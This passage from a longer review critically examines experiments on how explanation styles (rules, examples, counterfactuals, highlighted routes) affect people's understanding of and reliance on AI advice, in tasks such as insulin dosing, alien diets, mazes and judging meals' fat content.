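The researchers mistakenly report the same *F* value, 14.816, for naming the factor and for predicting the advice. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and for a given number of groups and people, each *F* value has only one *p*-value. An *F* of 14.816 fits the result for naming the factor, but the *p*-value of 0.264 for predicting the advice requires an *F* of about 1.4. Explanation style would then account for about 6% of the variation in predictions, not the reported 41%. The most likely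 cause of the error is that somebody copied the wrong line, since the other comparisons of the three groups on a single measure are consistent. If so, the conclusion does not change.

A bigger problem is that the task was easy. People without explanations named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, when guessing among three factors would have given 33%. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, and this seems right. Somebody who reads that a patient has diarrhoea and nausea, is in a good mood and has drunk some water hardly needs an explanation to pick the factor that matters. Participants had prior knowledge even though patients were excluded, because healthy people also have common sense about health. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a world about which nobody has intuitions. We only know that the task was too easy because one group saw no explanations.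 Without that group, the high scores of people who saw rules would have made rules look much more helpful than they were.

Rules could also do little to improve scores on the prediction task. Guessing between its two possible answers would be right half the time. Each factor moved the dose in only one direction, so a participant who remembered that alcohol means "lower" could often answer correctly without knowing the threshold. The researchers had expected rules to teach people the thresholds, but neither measure tested whether they had learned them. A question such as "At what temperature does the system start to advise more insulin?" might have revealed a benefit.

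Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that neither style enabled participants to predict the advice. The results support only the weaker claim that neither style significantly improved predictions compared with seeing the advice alone, which could be true even if all three groups predicted fairly well. However, most participants who received explanations told the researchers afterwards that they had difficulty applying them to new situations, which supports the stronger conclusion.

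### Feeling that one understands

The participants also rated their own understanding on an eight-item questionnaire. People who had seen rules gave higher ratings than people who had seen no explanation (*p* = 0.001). But across all participants, the ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (−0.01). Their correlation with how well people named the factor was weak and not significantly different from zero (0.19).

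These correlations are imprecise because there were so few people. The true value of the second could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so people may have had some insight into their own understanding, but a strong relationship is unlikely.

The questionnaire was reliable but lacked construct validity. Its items agreed closely with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.90), so they consistently measured something, perhaps confidence or a liking for clear statements, but not the understanding that people showed in the test. If Van der Waa and colleagues had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that rules improve understanding generally. They recommend combining self-reports with measures of behaviour, and using self-reports mainly for subjective things, such as how much somebody feels they understand.

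### Following advice and making good decisions

A different group of 45 people took part in the experiment on decisions. This time, participants found out after each of the 18 learning trials whether their choice was correct. The advice was right in 12 of these trials and wrong in six, so participants could work out when to distrust it. For instance, the advice was wrong at 28 °C because the patient needed more insulin in the heat, but the system's threshold was 31 °C. In the 30 test trials, participants saw the advice, with an explanation if their group received one, and chose a dose. The advice was right 66.7% of the time.

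People followed the advice more often when they saw examples (*p* < 0.001) or rules (*p* = 0.049) than when they saw no explanation. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (*p* = 0.068). The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups either (*p* = 0.192).

The result for rules is much more fragile than the result for examples. The researchers excluded one person in the rules group who had followed only a third of the advice, and they say this changed the outcome of the analysis. Including this person would have lowered the group's average and increased its spread, so the difference between rules and no explanation would almost certainly have missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

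Van der Waa and colleagues also write that explanations made people follow the advice more often even when it was incorrect. This is probably true, but their measure combines right and wrong advice, and they report no separate test for wrong advice. The distinction matters because following right advice more often is good. The advice was 66.7% accurate, so it was right in 20 of the 30 test trials. Suppose explanations lead a participant to follow four more pieces of advice. If all four are right, she makes four more correct decisions. If two are right and two are wrong, her score stays the same. The researchers found a clear rise in how often people followed advice and only a small, uncertain rise in correct decisions, which suggests that the additional advice they followed was partly right and partly wrong.

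That small rise is also a reason not to conclude that explanations don't help. With groups of 15, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which would be a very large effect for a sentence or two of text. Explanation style accounted for about 8% of the variation in correct decisions, and an experiment of this size would have less than an even chance of detecting a true effect that large. The group that saw examples had the highest average, although the researchers had predicted that examples would do harm by being persuasive. They say that little follows from this without more evidence.

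The two experiments also used different participants. This prevented the tests of understanding from influencing later decisions, but the researchers then couldn't check a central part of their theory, that people who understood the system better would also be better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Which conclusions carry beyond the experiment

Van der Waa and colleagues say that nobody should use their results to design a real system for insulin advice, because the participants were not patients and the system was far simpler than a real one. They say that research aimed at such a system should include patients. They wanted to test whether two popular styles of explanation have the effects researchers often attribute to them.

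The best-supported conclusion is that how well people feel they understand a system can differ from how well they can show they understand it. One well-controlled case is enough to show that this can happen, even with imaginary patients. The experiments also give good evidence that examples can make people follow advice more often without a comparable improvement in their decisions. They can't show how often either happens in clinics.

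The researchers' explanation for the weak results is more speculative. They think rules and examples failed mainly because they describe what the system does without giving the rationale, such as why heat should change the dose. Several participants said this rationale was missing. But no group received one, so the experiments provide no evidence that it would have helped. A fourth group given causal explanations would have tested the idea with little extra work, which is one advantage of a simple task.

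The researchers also mention that the learning phase may have been too short for participants to learn from examples, since it takes time to infer a threshold from them. A patient who uses a dose adviser several times a day would see more than 18 examples within a week or two. So the finding that examples don't improve understanding may hold only for people who are new to a system.

### Later studies with clinicians

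*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that was more realistic in most respects. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 real hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first without AI, then with the dose that a working model recommended, and then with that dose and an explanation listing the factors that contributed most. The researchers measured error as the distance from the dose that three specialists had agreed on.

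The average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin without AI to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. Only the drop from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant. He and colleagues suggest that AI assistance may sometimes need explanations to work, but the drop from 1.01 to 0.89, which would support this, was not significant. The clinicians also went through the conditions in the same order and saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale. As in the experiments with imagined patients, the effect on how people felt was clearer than the effect on how well they decided.

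He and colleagues also replaced the explanations with faulty ones in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of AI assistance, scored by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that doctors do take in what an explanation says, and that less experienced ones may be less able to reject a bad one. The researchers had constrained the normal explanations to agree with medical knowledge, which made them look more sensible to specialists but did not change the model that calculated the dose. A doctor could therefore see a reasonable justification for a dose that the model had reached in another way.

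Clinicians' opinions of rules are mixed. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw explanations of a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They rated their agreement that each explanation increased their trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Rules averaged 0.30, descriptions of what would change the prediction 0.37, and scores for the importance of each factor 0.54. The model and the participants were realistic, but the clinicians made no decisions that could be right or wrong, and there was no group without explanations, so the study can show which explanations clinicians like but not which ones help them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not match objective measures.

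In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four intensive-care physicians mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings. Three found if-then rules easy to understand and the other gave no answer, but all four considered the rules unsuitable for clinical work. They worried that rules would make the system seem simpler than it is and give users a false sense of security. Something similar happened when people saw rules about insulin and overrated their understanding. The objection comes from only four doctors from one research group, though, and Jung and colleagues did not test whether rules mislead anyone.

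There is less evidence from clinicians about examples. According to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer treatment. The interviews covered five types of explanation, including examples. Most participants viewed explanations favourably but remained sceptical of the AI.

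*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study outside medicine, comes closer to repeating the original findings. Participants estimated prices with help from an AI system, and some saw explanations that gave the range of values within which the AI's output would change, which is similar to stating a threshold. Like the rules about insulin, these explanations made people rely on the AI more and did not significantly improve their ability to reproduce its output. But they did help people judge the true price, so it would be a mistake to treat the lack of a significant improvement in the insulin experiment as a general fact about explanations that state thresholds.

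### Later studies with patients and diabetes decisions

Van der Waa and colleagues excluded patients partly because they feared that patients would have misconceptions. Kongdee, Parsia and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal dataset on glucose interpretation, treatment decisions and smartwatch visualisation*, found that these misconceptions are serious. They showed screens from glucose monitors to 17 people with type 1 diabetes and 10 carers. Fewer than 40% of their interpretations and 22% of their treatment decisions were correct by clinical guidelines, although 75% of the participants reported high confidence in managing the disease. But a real explanation would have to work for people with these misconceptions, and a test on healthy people cannot show whether it does, which casts doubt on this reason for excluding patients.

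Despite such differences between patients, researchers can test people who have the disease and still use a control group and standard cases. In *Glucose interpretation meaning and action* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 86 people with type 1 diabetes to use either ordinary glucose displays or displays with added text about what they meant. The text raised the score for correct answers from 74.38% to 85.15%, a highly significant difference. The group with the text nevertheless viewed its displays less favourably than the control group did, so here too, opinions were a poor guide to performance. Because the text explained glucose readings and not an AI system's advice, the study doesn't show whether explaining such advice with rules or examples would help.

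Wrong AI advice can still mislead people in simplified diabetes tasks. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. In 203 cases, participants had the right answer before the AI gave them wrong advice, and in 94 of these they switched to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also tested whether explanations improved accuracy, but their results are hard to interpret because they list visual explanations both among the methods that helped and among those that did not.

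Medical training may not solve this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Their task had only two options too, and the researchers caution that real clinical decisions often involve more.

None of these studies gave patients an AI's dose advice and varied the explanation. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), evaluators judged that over 90% of a language model's explanations of insulin control were consistent with the sensor data and with good teaching about diabetes, but we can't infer from this what patients would do after reading them. In the randomised trial *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, people with type 1 diabetes used an app for insulin doses in their own treatment. Researchers should be able to test patients' responses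 more directly by adding different explanations to such an app.

The real use case is also changing. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trend towards systems that adjust insulin with less work by the patient, based on a small number of varied trials. A patient with such a system may need to decide when to override it rather than which dose to take before each meal. An experiment about choosing doses would then resemble real use less than it did in 2021, even if researchers repeated it with patients and a working model.

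## Alien diets and mazes

Everyday intuitions about health made the test of understanding in the insulin experiment too easy. Other researchers have avoided this problem by inventing worlds, such as one where participants choose food for aliens. Participants don't know beforehand what aliens should eat, so someone who keeps choosing the right food has probably learned it during the experiment. A maze also reduces the influence of prior knowledge, without needing a story, because everything a person needs to solve it is on the screen.

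### Rules about alien food and medicine

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a rule-based explanation hard to use. They tested decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that a reader can scan for the one that applies. For example, a rule might recommend spices, or vegetables with grains, for a calm alien.

Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. It recommended meals in one version and drugs for symptoms such as a sore throat in the other. The researchers meant food to feel like a low-risk decision and medicine like a high-risk one. A dictionary on the screen listed the members of each category, so knowing that pasta is a grain gave no advantage. The invented antibiotics had names like Aerove and Athoxin, which begin with the same letter as "antibiotic", to make them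 about as easy to handle as food names. Every question concerned a different alien with its own rules, so participants couldn't reuse what they had learned. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, explained these differences in the story by describing the treatments as personalised medicine.

No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a real system, and asked three types of question about them:

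- In simulation, participants chose a food or drug that fitted the rules.
- In verification, they saw a recommendation and judged whether it fitted the rules.
- In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer to the verification question.

Separate experiments varied three properties of the rules. The first varied their size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each outcome. The second introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. The researchers either named and defined each concept on a separate line or wrote out the combination wherever it occurred. The third varied how many times each condition appeared, from 2 to 5.

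Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 150 in each of six experiments. They analysed data from only 367, mainly because the others had not answered a full set of practice questions correctly. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to reach a correct answer and how difficult they found the explanation on a five-point scale. Where two numbers appear, each is for one of the two domains.

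| Change to the rules | Extra seconds | Extra rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 and 2.4 | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 and 6.0 | 0.18 and 0.25 |
| Concepts named separately instead of written out | 7.9 and 13.0 | 0.12 and 0.23 |
| Each condition appears once more | 0.9 and 1.9 | 0.06 and 0.07 |

New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effects of lines and terms on time were significant in just one of the two domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. People who design such explanations had often tried to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that they should worry more about length and new concepts.

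None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably spent longer on difficult rules instead of making mistakes. In pilot studies, time limits greatly reduced accuracy. A rule that takes a relaxed participant 20 seconds longer might therefore cause errors in a busy workplace. Participants mostly rated slower questions as more difficult, but the researchers point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may simply have disliked slow questions.

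### Why two invented domains are a weak test

Lage and colleagues found similar trends in the food and medicine domains and suggest that there may be common design principles for explanations. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one domain.

This is weaker support for general principles of explanation than it seems. Judging by the published *p*-values, 13 of the 21 effects are differences between types of question, such as people taking longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions. Only eight concern the explanations. Four properties (the number of lines, terms and new concepts, and whether the concepts had names) each affected both time and rated difficulty. All eight effects agreed across the domains.

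The domains were also almost identical apart from their vocabulary. The researchers deliberately gave them the same logical structure, screen layout and form of explanation, and recruited similar people for both. This was sensible for a controlled comparison, but the agreement therefore mainly shows that the results don't depend on words about food. A hospital differs from both domains in ways that didn't vary between them, such as what its staff know and how often people interrupt them. Even the intended difference in risk may have been slight, since a wrong drug harmed nobody.

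Named concepts slowed participants down in the alien experiments, perhaps because participants had to look up each one. A name can help by replacing a long condition with a short label. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping only helps people who already know the agencies. A doctor who reads "sepsis" in a rule doesn't need to look it up, so named concepts might well save time in a clinic, which a third alien domain would not reveal.

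Lage and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a concept might matter. They also say researchers still need to show how performance on these basic tasks relates to finding errors in a model and deciding whether to trust it. In their experiments, the explanation contained the complete rules, and participants only had to apply them.

### Learning to feed aliens

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) introduced an online game whose rules participants have to discover. They designed it to test counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have produced a different output. For example, a bank's system might tell an applicant that an extra 200 dollars of monthly income would have got the loan approved.

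The player looks after a pack of small aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, the player feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on the combination. After every second round, all players see a summary of their last two choices. Players in the explanation group also see, for each choice, an alternative that would have produced a better result.

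Kuhl and colleagues followed much of van der Waa and colleagues' advice on designing experiments, but rejected handwritten explanations. They trained a model on artificial data about plants and growth, then computed counterfactual explanations from it with a standard method. Handwritten explanations give a researcher more control, but they can't show what happens when a real method produces an unhelpful one.

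In the first experiment, the pack grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The benefit of plant 2 stopped at five leaves, because the researchers didn't want players to succeed by just choosing the maximum. People don't know particular facts about an invented world, but they still bring general expectations to it, such as "more food is better", and the designers had to allow for these.

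The analysis included 39 of the 45 people recruited. All 19 players without explanations started with 20 aliens and finished with two, the lowest number the game allowed. Players who saw counterfactuals improved over the game, and the difference in progress between the groups was significant (*p* < 0.001). They also correctly classified an average of 3.0 of the five plants as relevant or irrelevant to growth, compared with 1.9 for players without explanations.

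Because the players without explanations had learned so little, the researchers ran a second experiment in which plant 5 no longer mattered. This time some players improved without explanations, but those who saw counterfactuals still did much better. The groups no longer differed significantly in how many plants they classified correctly, but everyone in the explanation group identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of the others.

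The size of the pack is a flawed measure of understanding. Each counterfactual was a better menu, so a player could do well by entering it in the next round without working out why it was better. The group without explanations received no such hint. A fairer comparison might give one group the better menu and another the better menu plus the reason for it. The results still show that counterfactuals help people get better outcomes from an unfamiliar system, which may be all that some users want.

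A later study with 161 players, *For Better or Worse* (2023), fits this interpretation. Some players saw what would have improved the outcome, and others saw what would have worsened it. Both kinds of counterfactual contain information about the system, but only the first kind is useful to copy, and players who received it performed best. They also had better explicit knowledge of the system than players who saw only worse outcomes, so copying alone probably doesn't explain their performance.

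### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

There are usually many changes that would improve an outcome, so a method has to choose which one to show. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared two ways of choosing. The closest counterfactual is the smallest change that works. A computer finds it by choosing the alternative input *x′* that minimises

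*ℓ*(*h*(*x′*), *y′*) + *C* × *θ*(*x′*, *x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *h*(*x′*) is the model's output for the alternative, and *y′* is the desired output. The first term, *ℓ*, penalises alternatives that don't give the desired output. The second, *θ*, penalises distance from the original input, and *C* sets how much that distance counts.

The closest alternative may be unrealistic. A bank's system might suggest a combination of income, age and savings that no customer has ever had. Researchers have therefore also required *x′* to be plausible. Kuhl and colleagues allowed only combinations that occurred in the model's training data. They trained the model on only 10,922 of about 3.3 million data points so that the closest and the plausible counterfactuals would usually differ.

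The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to help players more, by showing them typical examples. But among the 74 players in the analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals built up larger packs as the game went on (*p* = 0.017). The evidence is not especially strong. The researchers report significant differences in rounds 11 and 12, but their *p*-value of 0.012 for round 11 seems to lack the correction they intended for making twelve comparisons. With that correction it would be about 0.14, so only the difference in the final round is secure. The groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the explanations or how well they could say which plants mattered.

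Kuhl and colleagues explain the reversal convincingly. Somebody who knows nothing about alien diets can't tell which ones are plausible, so a plausible example seems no more natural than any other. But it differs more from what the player just did, which probably makes it harder to learn from.

For the same reason, the result shouldn't lead a bank to prefer closest counterfactuals. Loan applicants know a lot about which changes are realistic. In the game, every change is possible and has no side effects, but a person can't become younger, and a higher income usually leads to higher savings. The researchers recognise these limits. By removing prior knowledge, they also removed the main reason to care about plausibility. Their experiment is better evidence about novices exploring an unfamiliar dataset, which is the use they intended.

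### When it is worth checking an AI

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to study over-reliance. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce it, even though many people had expected a bad reason to make a person suspicious of the advice. Some researchers attributed this result to cognitive biases, such as trusting anything that comes with an explanation.

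Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. They can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but leads to mistakes whenever the AI is wrong. If this is right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier, and a larger reward for right answers should make people check more.

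Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person who checks its answer is always right. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking gains 20% of 50 cents, or 10 cents per maze on average. If it earns one cent, checking gains a fifth of a cent. A person who would spend a minute checking for 10 cents may not for a fifth of a cent. If an explanation cuts the checking time to five seconds, checking becomes more attractive for either reward.

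Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one led out. The mazes had grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The simulated AI suggested the right exit in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line. With four exits, a person who guessed would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a task with two answers. This lower rate of chance agreement makes real over-reliance easier to detect.

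The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in total:

- **Study 1** varied the size of the maze and whether people saw the highlighted route.
- **Study 2** compared the highlighted route with a written one ("left, up, right..."), which takes more effort to follow.
- **Study 3** made mistakes more obvious. The route either stopped at the wall it crossed or turned blue after it.
- **Study 4** paid one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.
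- **Study 5** measured how much money people would give up to have an explanation.

The table gives the main results on over-reliance. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first. The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability of including the true difference under the statistical model.

| Study and maze | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
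| 1, easy | No explanation vs highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1, medium | No explanation vs highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1, hard | No explanation vs highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2, medium | Written vs highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2, hard | Written vs highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4, hard | One cent vs 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
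| 4, hard | No explanation vs highlighted route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

These differences are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes; they are not percentage points. If they are in log-odds, the Study 1 estimate implies that someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions in hard mazes without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted route.

The best-supported result is that highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, which Study 4 also found with a second group of participants. The effect of payment also supports the idea that people respond to costs and benefits. In Study 5, people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits to get an explanation as well. They valued explanations about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and highlighted routes about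 19 credits more than written explanations.

The evidence that explanations help more as tasks get harder is less clear. The ranges for medium and hard mazes overlap a lot, so the true effects could be similar. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but this may simply be because there was little over-reliance to reduce. The researchers used only easy mazes that all six of their test solvers had got right, so people probably accepted few wrong suggestions even without an explanation.

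In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers recruited new people for the new kinds of explanation and compared them with participants from earlier studies, so they didn't randomly assign participants across all the conditions. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, although the recruitment criteria were the same.

In Study 3, people accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions when the route turned blue after crossing a wall. But only 15 people saw this version, and each probably saw just three wrong suggestions. A real system is also unlikely to offer such an explanation, because one that could detect its own illegal move would presumably suggest a different exit. The result suggests that over-reliance can disappear when mistakes are obvious.

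### Could this explain the earlier failures?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they didn't make checking the AI's answers much easier. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had people judge whether a text was positive or negative, which is easy to do alone. They also used questions from a law school admission test, which were hard to answer but came with explanations that were hard to follow. If reading the AI's argument takes as much effort as answering the question, people may as well ignore it.

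The account also fits the experiment on insulin decisions. When an explanation stated one of the system's wrong thresholds, only people who already knew the right one could spot the mistake, so the explanation did little to make checking easier. In a maze, anyone can see that a highlighted route is wrong if it crosses a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues present their account of the earlier studies as a conjecture, and it is rather flexible. Researchers can attribute one null result to an easy task and another to a complicated explanation, so it would be hard to find a null result that didn't fit. They could test the idea better by first measuring how long people take to do a task alone and how long they take to check an answer with the explanation. They could then predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance before running the main experiment.

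The larger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere is that a maze explanation can prove the answer correct. If a continuous route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Most explanations of AI systems can't do this. A heatmap on a photograph of a mole, for example, can look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention this limitation, and also that their explanations described the AI's route perfectly. Their experiments refute the general claim that explanations can't reduce over-reliance, but give much less reason to expect that the kinds of explanation doctors or loan officers usually see would reduce it.

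### Motivation and stakes in an invented world

Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, weigh up fictional and real settings for a planned study. Fiction forces participants to rely on the explanation. But people may find an extraterrestrial patient hard to relate to, so they may put in less effort and not appreciate how serious a mistake would be. That possibility makes it harder to interpret the similar results that Lage and colleagues found for food and medicine, because risk may make little difference to how people use rules, or participants may have felt no risk in either case.

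Researchers have tried to make up for this with games and role play. The best Alien Zoo players earned a bonus, and Kuhl and colleagues think that having a goal and constant feedback helped people learn. They contrast their results with an experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which people studied a system with inputs called A, B and C and gained nothing from what-if explanations. Both tasks were abstract, so a fictional task isn't necessarily dull. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so motivation is only one possible reason for the different results. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of AI alerts, had participants play drone supervisors on a challenging mission, partly to keep them engaged through 20 trials.

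A game can also motivate people more than work does. Some participants in the maze studies enjoyed the puzzles, which would make them more willing to check the AI. Someone who has already reviewed many loan applications that day may be less willing.

Fictional tasks can include some of the pressures of real work. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) adapted the alien medicine task by asking people to act as doctors on a shift and adding timers. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without time pressure. Those under pressure over-relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation and explanation before making their own decision than when they saw them afterwards or only some of the time. This difference did not appear without time pressure. A study with only relaxed participants could therefore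 have missed a risk of showing the recommendation first. The AI always gave its recommendation and explanation together, so the experiment can't show what the explanation contributed.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off during the session. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept behaving in much the same way after it ended. This carryover is easy to discover with imaginary patients, and it suggests that researchers studying time pressure should assign a separate group to each condition.

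### Adding knowledge back

Expertise is harder to add to a fictional task, because a short lesson cannot reproduce an expert's years of knowledge. One alternative is to use the same explanations in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) did this with one app that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving and another that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Most participants would have had few beliefs about the chemicals, even though they were not from an invented world.

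In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. In the second, people made their own decisions instead. The apps were correct in both experiments, and people were more accurate and found the explanations more helpful in the familiar domain, alcohol. In two further experiments the apps were wrong, and people did worse and found the explanations less helpful in the familiar domain.

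Celar and Byrne's results suggest that prior knowledge does more than add noise to a measurement, and that researchers therefore lose something by removing it. Its effect depended on whether the AI was right, which an experiment with aliens couldn't have detected. But all the participants saw some kind of explanation, so we don't know whether explanations were more or less useful in the familiar domain. The two domains, alcohol limits and chemical safety, also differ in ways other than familiarity.

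Celar and Byrne also compared counterfactual explanations ("would have been over the limit if...") with causal ones ("was under the limit because..."). Counterfactuals did not help participants predict the app's decisions any better than causal explanations did, but they did help participants make better decisions of their own. So the task can change which explanation looks better even when the story stays the same.

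More recent designs use both invented and familiar settings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or none for an AI agent in a modified version of the game Crafter. It tested whether people without AI expertise could identify why the agent had failed. This task is closer to a practical use of explanations than predicting the next output, although the setting is still a game.

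*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment on loan applications, which most people know something about. Of its six groups, one works without AI, another sees the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the other four also see one type of explanation each (examples, the importance of each feature, a rule or counterfactuals). Each participant sees both correct and incorrect predictions. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, which was not possible in Celar and Byrne's experiments. Researchers would need a matching set of invented cases to find out how much the effect depends on what people already know about loans.

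Small and colleagues lean towards real settings for their own study, but as a compromise they suggest keeping a realistic scenario and replacing the familiar terms with made-up ones. Participants would understand what is at stake in a loan or a diagnosis but couldn't rely on what they know about particular drugs or financial products. This would probably help motivate them, but it would still leave out expertise.

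## Judging the fat content of meals

Celar and Byrne's results differed depending on whether people predicted an app's decisions or made their own. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) devoted a study to this difference, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They suspected that tests in which people predict an AI's answers are a poor guide to how people use explanations when making decisions.

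### The same photographs in two tasks

Both online experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. In one error, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

Participants who were given explanations saw a different style in each half of the session. Example-based explanations showed four other plates the AI had classed as similar. Ingredient lists named the main foods the AI had recognised, rightly or wrongly. The researchers call the examples inductive, because people have to work out a pattern from them, and the ingredient lists deductive.

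In the prediction experiment, people saw the plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no AI. In the table, predictions are correct if they match the AI's answer, and decisions are correct if they match the true fat content.

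| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 183 | 65 |
| Also on the screen | True fat content | The AI's answer |
| AI that more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| AI that more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Correct overall | 64% with either style | 74%, with no significant difference between styles |
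| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |

The reversal in trust and preference is probably real. The researchers tested for a preference within each experiment and did not compare the experiments directly, but by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce the gap in trust between them only about once in a thousand times. They also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The preferences were not strong, though. At least 35% of people disagreed with the majority each time, and on a five-point scale, average trust in the two styles differed by only 0.15 points in one experiment and 0.24 in the other.

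In the decision experiment, people preferred ingredient lists but were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers when they saw examples (*p* = 0.01). Each person saw only three wrong answers with each type of explanation, and on average they rejected about 0.5 more with examples. This difference was too small to change overall accuracy much, because the AI was usually right, and in those cases people scored 78% with examples and 81% with lists.

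Explanations of either kind helped a little. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with only the AI's answer, and 74% with the answer and an explanation. The AI on its own would have been right 75% of the time.

### Studying the explanation or skipping it

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of mental effort. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when they make a decision they can look at the plate, accept the AI's answer and ignore the explanation. This resembles the account of the maze experiments, in which people check an AI only when checking is worth the effort.

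In the prediction experiment, 61% of people said that ingredient lists took more thought than examples. The researchers suggest that this is why people who had to use the explanations preferred examples. People making decisions could follow the AI instead of examining a list. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent system.

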